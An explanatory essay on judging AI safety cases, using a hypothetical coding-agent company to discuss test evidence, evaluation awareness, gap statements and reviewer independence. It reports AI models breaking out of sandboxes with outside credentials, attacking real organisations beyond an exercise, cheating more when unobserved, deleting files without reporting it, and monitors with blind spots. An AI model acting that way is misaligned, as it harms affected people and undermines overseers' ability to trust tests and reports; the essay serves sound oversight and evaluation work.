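$$\frac{P(e \mid c) - P(e \mid \text{not } c)}{P(e \mid c) + P(e \mid \text{not } c)}$$

It runs from −1, for evidence that refutes the claim, through 0, for evidence that makes no difference, up to 1.

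Say the company tempts its agent to exceed its permissions, and the agent resists. A well-behaved agent would resist 95% of the time. The temptation is weak, so a badly behaved agent would resist 60% of the time, and the measure is 0.35 ÷ 1.55, or about 0.23. If the company made the exercise so tempting that a badly behaved agent resisted only 5% of the time, the same pass would score 0.90. (These percentages are invented.)

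Some evidence sounds impressive but adds no support for a claim. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers had validated the tool for judging test results on an earlier version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, the old validation is about equally likely whether or not the tool can judge the new requirements, so it adds nothing. They don't recommend working out actual figures in most cases. To expose evidence like this, it is usually enough to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, and to answer "low", "medium" or "high".

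### Three questions for any test

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, judged each set of tests in a published safety case on the same three points. They suit any developer's test, including the company's 1,000 trial tasks:

- **Does the test measure the property claimed?** The company claims that its agent takes no serious unauthorised action. If the trial tasks never put anything forbidden within the agent's reach, they only measured whether it can finish ordinary coding jobs.
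- **Is the result solid on that test?** The agent might do worse with reworded instructions, more attempts or a stricter scoring script.
- **Does the result carry over to deployment?** In real use the agent may have longer sessions, more tools and a memory of earlier work, and it deals with people who behave unpredictably.

A test can do reasonably well on the first two and badly on the last. DeepMind's tests, for example, gave moderate support to claims about the test tasks but only weak support to claims about deployment. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reported these grades in words because the likelihoods were subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Also, most of the disagreement was about what the tests measured and whether the results would transfer, and more careful arithmetic wouldn't settle those questions.

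### Counting clean runs

Even a perfectly realistic test can say little about rare failures. If an agent fails in a fraction $p$ of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. With 1,000 runs and a failure rate of 0.3%, that chance is about 5%. A reader can therefore reject any higher rate with 95% confidence, but can't reject a lower one. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solving for $p$ gives the general rule, which statisticians call the *rule of three*:

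$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the company's agent does 100,000 tasks in six months, a thousand clean runs cannot rule out 300 failures in that time. The company claimed only a 0.1% chance of any serious unauthorised harm over the six months, which works out at one failure per 100 million tasks. To show this from clean runs alone, it would need about 300 million of them.

How much evidence the 1,000 runs provide depends on which failure rate the reader is worried about. This table compares a true failure rate of one in a million with three higher rates.

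| Worse failure rate | Chance of 1,000 clean runs at that rate | Support for "one in a million" over that rate (Kemeny–Oppenheim) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 1.00 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.05 |

The clean record practically rules out an agent that fails once in 100 tasks, but it is very weak evidence against one that fails once in 10,000. Such an agent would cause about ten serious failures in six months.

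In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined the limits of testing for the most critical software. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini showed that someone who starts with no strong opinion and watches a system run for a given time without failing should give only about even odds that it will run that long again without failing. Testing can therefore support modest reliability claims, but not one as strong as the aircraft target. They thought other kinds of evidence would support somewhat stronger claims, but still far short of that target.

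Developers can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, so they can collect far more test runs than an aircraft maker could. But the extra runs help only if they are independent, somebody notices the failures, and the agent fails as often in tests as in use.

Test runs can easily fail to be independent. If the 1,000 runs were 25 tasks repeated 40 times each, and the agent does much the same thing on every repeat, the company effectively has 25 trials. The upper limit is then about 11% instead of 0.3%.

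Missed failures also raise the upper limit on the agent's failure rate. If the company's checker catches only half of failures, 1,000 runs with none detected are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6%. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this problem when it used an automated monitor to count how often models cheated in its evaluations. It had compared the monitor with examples of cheating that staff had found by hand, but still published its counts as lower bounds because the monitor might have missed some cases.

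Repeating the same tests, however many times, can't show that the agent's failure rate in testing matches its failure rate in use. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues conclude from experience in other safety-critical industries that behavioural tests alone can't justify a high-criticality deployment of a system whose inner workings nobody understands.

### Tests that the model recognises

Unlike a car in a crash test, a language model may detect that it is being tested and act differently as a result. Researchers call this detection *evaluation awareness*.

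On December 2, AISI described its recent testing in a post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to an account of the findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

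The same model had done well in Anthropic's own tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reported that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The improvement could be due to better training or to the model being better at recognising tests. In October, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) had already reported that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better.

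A model can wonder whether it is in a test, decide that it probably is, and still do what it would have done anyway, so the 96% figure doesn't establish that suspecting a test changed the model's behavior. The figure also comes from AISI's test, and the rate in Anthropic's sandbox may be different.

Still, awareness can make a pass much less valuable at rates far below 96%. A badly behaved agent that didn't recognise the company's harder exercise would pass it 5% of the time. If the agent recognised the exercise half the time, and always behaved when it did, it would pass 52.5% of the time, and the value of a pass would drop from 0.90 to 0.29. If it recognised the exercise 90% of the time, the value would be 0.02. The company can make up some of the loss by running more exercises if recognition is a matter of chance on each run, but not if the agent recognises every exercise of that kind.

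There is some direct evidence that an agent's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. In the LessWrong forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when an added line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model with different safeguards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*), so the result bears on both.

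This work took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Telling a model it is in a test is also different from letting it work that out. But the 34% may be too low, since the model could have guessed it was in a test without the extra line. Fable 5.2 had a cheating rate of about zero in almost every environment of peralice's own benchmark, but then cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws.

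Awareness of being tested, or what looks like it, can also make results worse. In July, AISI ran a hacking exercise in which it deliberately gave Mythos 5 real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI reran the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

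They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that attacks because it has convinced itself that nobody is real could do the same in deployment. Good behaviour seems to deserve less weight, because a model that behaves well because it has spotted a test doesn't have that reason to behave well in deployment.

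### How a developer could answer the doubt

Evaluation awareness is a reason to doubt that the 3.1% figure applies outside the sandbox. A reader can have this doubt without disputing the figure or believing that Mythos 5.2 is badly behaved.

Recounting the results or repeating the same test therefore won't remove the doubt. A developer has to show that the model behaves the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls this *evaluation invariance* and criticises the Mythos 5.2 system card for reporting how common evaluation awareness is but little or nothing about how much it changes behaviour, or in which direction. METR had made much the same point about an earlier model in March.

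The simplest experiment is to run the same task with and without signs that it is a test, as peralice did. If the rate of misconduct stays the same over many tasks, a reader can worry less. If it changes, the developer at least has a correction factor. Fable 5.2's misconduct rose about fivefold without the extra line, and applying that factor to the coding-agent company's 1,000 clean runs would raise the upper limit on its agent's misconduct rate from 0.3% to 1.5%. This factor comes from a single task, so it is only an illustration, but the company could measure its own.

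Comparing the runs in which a model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't takes less work, since the transcripts already exist, but it is less convincing. The runs that prompt suspicion are probably the most artificial, so any difference in behaviour could come from the tasks rather than the suspicion. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. Researchers at Anthropic picked case studies in which the model hadn't voiced any suspicion, and wrote that this was "far from enough" to rule out subtler forms of awareness. Anthropic's August risk report lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

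The most useful check is probably to compare how often the agent misbehaves in tests and in real use. Minor misconduct, such as overstating what a piece of code does, is common enough to count in both. If the company's tests predict three cases per 1,000 tasks and its records of real use show about three, that is evidence that the tests predict minor misconduct accurately. If the records show 15, the company should stop relying on the tests. Even a close match wouldn't prove that the tests predict serious misconduct equally well, because a model may be more careful about when it does something serious.

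### Time in use without a major incident

Evidence from real use avoids much of the problem of whether test results carry over to deployment, and developers and reviewers both rely on it. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

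An agent that often did obvious damage would almost certainly have attracted attention within weeks, so a few weeks without reported incidents is strong evidence that the deployed agent doesn't. But an agent that misbehaves once in ten million tasks, or only with unusually broad access, would probably also have gone a few weeks without a reported incident. Members of the public also don't give a model the permissions it gets inside the company that built it, so a good record with them is weaker evidence about internal use.

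For the coding-agent company, six months and 100,000 real tasks without a serious failure would lower the upper limit on the rate of such failures to three in 100,000, a hundredth of the limit from its 1,000 trials, provided that somebody would have noticed a failure. People would notice a deleted database within minutes but might never notice a copied password. Anthropic's record in June showed no sign of the January break-in that the company later described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A company that cites its record should therefore explain how someone would have discovered a failure, and how soon.

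Anthropic also argues in its August report that experience with its previous models makes severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment unlikely in the models the report covers. This argument holds only to the extent that the new models resemble the old ones. In the sandbox test, the rate fell from 39% to 3.1% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, which were only a few months apart. That was an improvement, but it shows how quickly a model's record can become out of date.

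### Tests by outsiders

A developer can choose which of its own results to publish, and may have trained the model on similar tasks. Outside tests can avoid both problems. In December, Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public record of its safety tests. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company's researchers write the tests, run each new model on them and publish every result. They keep the questions private so they don't end up in training data.

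One of the tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it used 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

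Differences that large are good evidence for choosing between models, but weaker evidence about any particular deployment. The figures are averages over the 25 scenarios, so 0.8% could mean that a model cheats occasionally in all of them, or in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, the average would understate the risk for a company whose daily work resembles that one scenario. The test also doesn't show whether a deployer's permissions and monitoring would contain the consequences of cheating.

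Keeping the questions private does not prevent evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise a test it has never seen. If the models that look most careful are also the best at spotting tests, that ability may explain some of the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan could check this by adding and removing cues, as peralice did.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers have tools that can partly read a model's internal activity, which may reveal things the model doesn't write down. Anthropic used such tools on transcripts from its automated audit of Mythos 5.2. According to cheema, an investigator examined each transcript with the tools, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the tools' readings linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared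 with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

This figure is closer to what a reader needs than the 96%, because it concerns choices and not just passing thoughts. Anthropic also published it about its own audit, though it is damaging. But a model that takes a test into account might become more careful or, like Mythos 5 in July, more reckless, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. A judge's opinion that awareness of the test shaped a choice is also weaker evidence than an experiment in which researchers change that awareness and see whether the choice changes.

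When a developer reports that it looked inside a model and found nothing wrong, readers still need to know how often its tools detect faults that exist. The developer can estimate this by training a fault into a model and giving the model to investigators who don't know what the fault is. Suppose they find it 80% of the time and raise a false alarm on 5% of sound models. A clean result then scores 0.65 on the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure, far higher than the score for passing a test that the model probably recognised. The estimate is probably somewhat generous, because a planted fault may be easier to find than one that developed by itself.

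## Stating the gaps that remain

However thoroughly the coding-agent company tests, some doubts will probably remain. Suppose it discovers that its monitor receives records of jobs that engineers start by hand, but not of scheduled overnight jobs. If the company goes ahead anyway, it should give its readers a *gap statement*, an explicit account of what its argument leaves unproved, untested or out of scope.

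Companies publish several things that look similar to a gap statement. A general disclaimer, such as "no monitoring system is perfect", is equally true of an excellent monitor and a useless one. A list of future work, such as "we plan to monitor more kinds of job", describes the company's intentions and leaves readers to guess what the monitor misses today. An accepted *residual doubt* is a particular doubt that somebody with authority has examined and decided to accept because they judged the remaining risk tolerable. A gap statement should report any such decision, but it may also describe a gap that nobody has accepted yet.

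### When a doubt may stay

Under Assurance 2.0, a gap that remains an open doubt leaves every claim above it unsupported. The writers of a safety case can close the doubt by refuting it, or by examining it and accepting it as a residual doubt. According to Barrett and colleagues, if investigators confirm a doubt that exactly contradicts a claim, the claim is false. If they confirm a more exploratory doubt, or can't settle the matter either way, the claim is unsupported, so a company gains nothing by reporting that it looked into a problem and couldn't tell.

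The company's sub-claim that monitoring covers all of the agent's activity is false because the overnight jobs are not monitored. An executive can't make it true by accepting the gap. The company first has to narrow the sub-claim to the jobs that the monitor covers. Then it needs a separate argument that the overnight jobs are safe enough without monitoring, perhaps because their permissions are very limited. Somebody can accept a small remaining doubt about that argument.

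Accepting a residual doubt requires explicitly assessing how severe and how likely the harm could be. Barrett and colleagues treat residual doubts as minor by definition, which stops a company from accepting a serious one. But they found no method in Assurance 2.0 for making the assessment, and they had trouble making it for their seven-day example. The developer in that example relies on monitoring to catch new kinds of cyberattack because nobody can predict them. Accepting a doubt about the monitoring would therefore mean estimating the harm from unknown attacks. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, so that the argument depends less on foreseeing each danger.

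The coding-agent company has the same problem on a smaller scale. It can't estimate what the agent does overnight, because it has no records, but it can work out the worst that the overnight permissions would allow. That worst case holds only if the permissions don't change. Barrett and colleagues propose a category of "contextual doubt" for conditions outside the developer's control, and a customer giving the overnight jobs wider access would be an example.

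### What to include

A reader who has to decide whether to rely on the claim needs seven things from a gap statement:

1. the claim that the gap affects
2. the evidence that is missing
3. the likely size of the effect
4. the reason the gap is tolerable
5. the person who accepted it, and when
6. the events that would reopen the question
7. anything that the company is withholding from the public, and why

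Engineers may already have much of this on a Defeater Card. But a card is a working record of one doubt, and a gap statement has to make sense to someone who hasn't seen the rest of the file.

The company might write this about the overnight jobs:

> Our monitoring is extensive, but it may not cover all activity. We are continually working to improve it.

Nobody could learn from this whether the monitor misses one job in a thousand or half of them. A better version would be:

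> Our monitor does not cover scheduled overnight jobs, which make up about 8% of the agent's tasks. We found this by comparing the monitor's records with our usage bills. We have withdrawn our claim that monitoring covers all activity, and now claim only that it covers the other 92%. We have no evidence about how the agent behaves overnight. Overnight jobs cannot read customer data or change live systems, and staff review their output before anyone uses it. We have raised our estimate of the chance of serious harm in six months from 0.1% to 0.3%. Our head of security accepted this on 3 March. We will reopen the decision if the permissions change, if overnight jobs exceed 10% of tasks, or on 1 June at the latest. We are withholding the names of the systems involved for security reasons, but an outside reviewer has seen them.

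A reader can use the 8% figure to check other parts of the argument. The monitor flagged 95% of staged misconduct, and the company claims that it flags at least 90% of serious misconduct. If 8% of misconduct happens overnight, the monitor flags only about 87% of the total (95% of 92%), so the company has to narrow that claim too. If a quarter of it does, the monitor flags only about 71%.

A sceptical reader could still object to the 0.3%, which is a judgement, but the statement at least shows that the case for tolerating the gap now depends on the overnight permissions. The reader should therefore ask how the company tested them.

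Withholding some details is reasonable, since a precise description of a blind spot could help someone exploit it. Anthropic said it redacted text from its 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview because the text would make misuse easier or would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) also said who had read the full version and that it had asked those readers whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) opens with a redaction summary, and METR had the right to disclose whether any of its findings depended significantly on redacted material. Such a disclosure helps readers tell whether the missing text matters to the conclusion.

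Withholding the uncertainty is harder to justify. The public version of Anthropic's August report stated that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under double, which the company suspected was too high, but the company added that the true figure could plausibly be more than double. Anthropic could presumably have published that last remark without revealing the data behind it.

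### The Nimrod safety case

The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft shows what can happen when a customer doesn't know how much of it is unfinished. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) attributed the 2006 Nimrod fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. The fire caused Britain's largest loss of service personnel in one incident since the Falklands War. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up the safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

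Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe was in both groups. For many of the open hazards, BAE had written only a vague recommendation for "further work", according to the summary of the review reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

At handover meetings in 2004, two years before the aircraft was lost, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had properly completed the task. The review concluded that BAE "deliberately did not disclose to its customer" how much it had left open and unclassified, and that this gave the team and QinetiQ a false sense of security.

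The review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. It held three BAE managers primarily responsible for the defective work and the misleading handover, and also criticised the project team and QinetiQ. British military aviation now has its own regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, whose manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, uses Nimrod as an example in its chapter on common pitfalls.

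BAE had recorded the gaps by marking those hazards "Open". But the customer's representatives didn't know how many there were, and the phrase "further work" didn't describe the danger of flying before that work was done. Under the rule in Assurance 2.0, one open hazard that could destroy the aircraft would have left the top-level claim unsupported. A frank handover might not have saved the crew, because the project team also assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, but it would at least have given the customer a reason to ask about the fire hazard.

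### The limitations in Anthropic's August report

Anthropic did more than BAE to put its gaps in front of readers. The misalignment section of the August 2026 report from Anthropic has a part on limitations and another on considerations outside its scope, and an appendix lists "important limitations" of its internal monitoring. The main limitations are four ways in which the company could be wrong:

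- Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
- Relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.
- Evaluation awareness might be more common than it believes.
- Misalignment that appears only in certain contexts might be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

These limitations are much better than a disclaimer because a reader can match most of them to particular claims. For example, the limitation about covert capabilities concerns the inability claim, which comes first in Anthropic's argument. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic later acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the inability claim did, so a reader knows that this gap matters more than most.

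The likely size of the effect is much less clear, because "stronger than we believe" gives a direction but no amount. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" an overall rating of "very low" for misalignment, but chose "low" because it was less certain. A one-step change on a verbal scale can't show how much each of the four limitations contributed. Mowshowitz complains more generally that Anthropic several times concedes a version of his objection and then leaves its conclusion unchanged.

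We know a little about who accepted the remaining doubt. In the review that Anthropic commissioned from its own model, Claude wrote that the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It would help to know which gap they disagreed about, because a dispute over how good the monitoring is should worry a reader more than a dispute over wording.

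In its review, Claude criticized Anthropic for fully redacting an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment. Claude thought Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. It also judged one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called these criticisms fair and published them, but did not fix the problems before publishing. It wrote that some of them would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time.

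The limits on scope may matter most to a company that wants to deploy a coding agent. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's misalignment assessment covers only present models and explicitly excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. Cyber risk isn't one of the report's core threat models either. These exclusions are defensible in a report about catastrophes. But a customer is much more likely to lose a database to an agent's honest mistake than to sabotage, and the "low" risk rating doesn't cover honest mistakes.

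Anthropic describes some other gaps more usefully. Axios quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" about automated research than before, because its most concrete tests no longer detect improvements in its models. Here the company states the claim, what evidence is missing and how that affects its confidence.

The most complete account concerns the biological-weapons filters that didn't run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms for 11 months. According to The Next Web, a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the problem didn't appear in the logs. About 50,000 people had access. To estimate the damage, Anthropic had a model read every message people sent during that period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate testing.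 Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

A search by a model can miss things, as Anthropic's July search for break-ins did. Still, a reader can follow how the company reached its conclusion and decide how far to trust it. Anthropic's February report hadn't considered the feedback platforms, so the company used the finding to raise its February rating for that risk from "very low" to "low". It also concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Developers can't list gaps they haven't found, but after finding a large one, they can allow for the possibility of others.

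A reader can also judge a gap statement by what the company does afterwards. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a follow-up to the summer's incidents, that it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. It was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The company was repairing a known gap, but "most" means that some internal use remained outside this monitoring, and a reader doesn't know how much.

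### Less confidence in the claim, more in its author

When the coding-agent company admits that it doesn't monitor overnight jobs, a reader should become less confident that its monitoring is adequate. But the reader may also reasonably trust the company more, because a less careful or less honest company would have said nothing. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

An example with invented figures shows how they can balance. Suppose a reader thinks the company is equally likely to be careful or careless. Each of the four sub-claims besides the one about coverage is 97% likely to be true if the company is careful, and 85% likely if it is careless. The reader should then be about 70% confident that all four are true. With 90% confidence in the sub-claim about coverage, confidence in the whole case is about 63%.

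Now the company publishes its detailed gap statement. A careful company would do so 60% of the time and a careless one 10% of the time, so the reader becomes about 86% sure that the company is careful. Confidence in the other four sub-claims rises to 83%. The effect on the whole case depends on how much confidence the reader has in the narrower argument about monitoring and overnight permissions that replaces the old sub-claim:

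| Confidence in the new argument | Confidence in the whole case |
|---|---|
| 85% | 71% |
| 75% | 63% |
| 50% | 42% |

The company's openness about a gap supports the other sub-claims only because a careful company would probably have reported problems with those too. It doesn't make the overnight jobs any safer. A small admitted gap can therefore raise confidence in the whole case, but a large one lowers it however honest the company is.

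Readers should arguably give less credit than this, because a company that overlooked one kind of job may have overlooked others. Anthropic drew that conclusion about its own filters. How much credit to give depends largely on how the gap was found. The coding-agent company found its gap by checking its records against its bills, which suggests that it would find similar ones. If a customer had found it by chance, the same statement would suggest that the company's own searches are poor. According to The Next Web, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. It responded within 90 minutes, but the access had been open for several weeks.

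The overnight jobs are just as dangerous whether or not the company mentions them, so a reader who loses confidence after reading the statement was too confident before. If a company's best reason for leaving out a gap is that readers would trust the deployment less, those readers need to know about it.

### Long lists and silent rivals

A company could also use gap statements to protect itself. If it lists 50 limitations, it can respond to almost any accident by saying that it gave warning. A long list may also make it harder to show that the company misled anyone under a law such as California's SB 53. Readers are unlikely to find the one alarming item in a document as long as Anthropic's 186-page August report. Haddon-Cave's review criticised a culture of "paper safety", and Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists what the review wanted instead, including safety cases that are succinct,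 proportionate and easy to understand.

It would be better to rank the gaps by their effect on the top-level claim than just to shorten the list, because a company would probably cut the embarrassing items first. The largest gaps would go beside the overall rating and the rest in an appendix. Requiring a name and a reason for each accepted gap also makes the list less useful for avoiding blame, since it records who decided to go ahead.

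The other objection is that openness gets punished when competitors stay silent. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems, members of Congress demanded more information. In their first letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), they raised possible negligence and complained that the company hadn't released the relevant logs. In a follow-up letter, they listed questions that the company had failed to answer fully. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, and an executive at one of those rivals might conclude from Anthropic's experience that silence is safer.

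This objection has some force, but the letters only partly support it. Congress was reacting to break-ins, which would have caused at least as much anger if a victim had revealed them. Several follow-up questions also concerned things that a fuller gap statement would have covered. The Office of Rep. Casar asked what period and which models the search of 141,006 runs had covered, and which internal systems a compromised model could reach. It also asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that there had been only three incidents, which was a good question because there turned out to be a fourth.

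Honest companies would be at less of a disadvantage if every developer had to describe its gaps in the same form. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. With a common form, customers could see that one company leaves 8% of tasks unmonitored and another 20%, and they would notice a blank entry. Anthropic says it publishes its failures partly so that other developers will check for the same ones. Until customers or regulators demand such a form, a developer that reports 8% may lose business to one that has never measured its figure.

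## What makes an outside check independent

The coding-agent company ends its gap statement by saying that an outside reviewer has seen the details it withheld. How much this should reassure a reader depends on the reviewer. The reviewer could be a security firm that a group of customers hired and sent in for a month, or an old colleague of the chief executive who read one document in an afternoon and agreed to publish nothing without permission.

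### The parts of independence

It helps to split independence into six questions, because a reviewer can do well on some and badly on others:

1. Who chooses the reviewer, and who pays?
2. Does the reviewer have financial or social ties to the developer?
3. What may the reviewer see?
4. May the reviewer publish without the developer's permission?
5. Who can remove parts of the text, or end the work?
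6. Does the reviewer have enough skill and staff?

The last question concerns independence as well as competence, because a reviewer who can't judge the evidence has to take the developer's word for it.

Two well-known evaluators of AI models disagree on whether to charge the companies they assess. METR is funded by donations, though it accepts access and free tokens (prepaid use of a company's models) from those companies. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, and Apollo generally asks its clients for the market rate. It refuses work where pay depends on the result, takes no grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and recuses staff with a financial interest in them.

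Both policies are reasonable, but neither affects who chooses the reviewer. A developer that can choose its own reviewer can pick a lenient one, paid or unpaid. An unpaid reviewer may also want to be invited back, because it needs access to the most advanced models to study them.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best experimental evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, India (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The state required certain plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report the readings to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

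The economists, working with the regulator, randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group carried on as before. For the other, they made several changes together over two years. They assigned auditors to plants at random, paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund, and sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also tied part of the auditors' pay to accuracy.

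Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the reported readings fell just under the limit.

A clean report was therefore almost worthless as evidence that a plant was within the limit. Of every 100 plants, 59 were over the limit, but only 7 failed their audits. Even if all 7 really were over it, the other 52 passed. So 52 of the 93 plants with clean reports, or 56%, were over the limit, compared with 59% of all plants.

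Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems during the same period also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly among the heaviest polluters.

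### How far the result carries over to AI

AI developers also choose their reviewers, so the finding that the same person reports differently under different arrangements is relevant here. It suggests that knowing the reviewers are honest isn't enough to establish that they are independent. But several features of the trial have no good counterpart in AI.

Most importantly, a technician can remeasure a chimney, but nobody can measure the chance of a rare catastrophe. That means nobody can catch a reviewer who calls the chance "low" when it is really medium. A second reviewer could still recheck many of the smaller claims behind that rating, for example by rescoring the coding-agent company's 200 staged cases or comparing the monitor's records with the usage bills. A first reviewer who knew this might happen would have a reason to be careful.

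Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified reviewers, and few organisations can assess a frontier AI developer. The plants in Gujarat had to worry about a regulator, but a developer that gets a bad review of its agent's safeguards may face only embarrassment.

The errors are probably of a different kind too. An auditor who writes down 140 when the instrument reads 300 knows the figure is false. A reviewer of an AI safety case is more likely to soften a sentence or give a friend the benefit of the doubt, perhaps without noticing. Better incentives should reduce such errors, but probably not by as much as 80%.

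The economists also tested their changes as a package, so we can't tell from the trial how much each one contributed. This matters because AI evaluators have adopted only some of the changes. METR doesn't take cash from its clients, but the client still chooses the reviewer, and nobody routinely sends a second team to repeat a sample of the work.

Brundage and colleagues want to go further. They propose standard terms of engagement, so that developers can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and compulsory disclosure of financial relationships. People moving between developers and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. (Several of the paper's many authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could do such audits,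 which is worth knowing when they recommend more auditing.)

### What the reviewer gets to see

A reviewer who sees only published documents can still do useful work. Someone who read the coding-agent company's gap statement could work out that its detection claim no longer held once 8% of tasks went unmonitored. Mowshowitz's long commentary on Anthropic's August report is a check of this kind. Such checks need nobody's permission and the developer can't redact them, but they can only find faults that show in what the developer chose to publish.

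The next step is to let the reviewer read the unredacted report and ask questions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the redacted and unredacted drafts so METR could compare them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about the February 2026 report, also drew on material from an earlier review. For that earlier review, METR had read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, read a draft of the company's internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

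A reviewer at this level can find out whether the redactions hide anything important, but the developer still writes the document and answers the reviewer's questions. The developer can't tell the reviewer about problems it doesn't know of, such as a monitor that misses overnight jobs.

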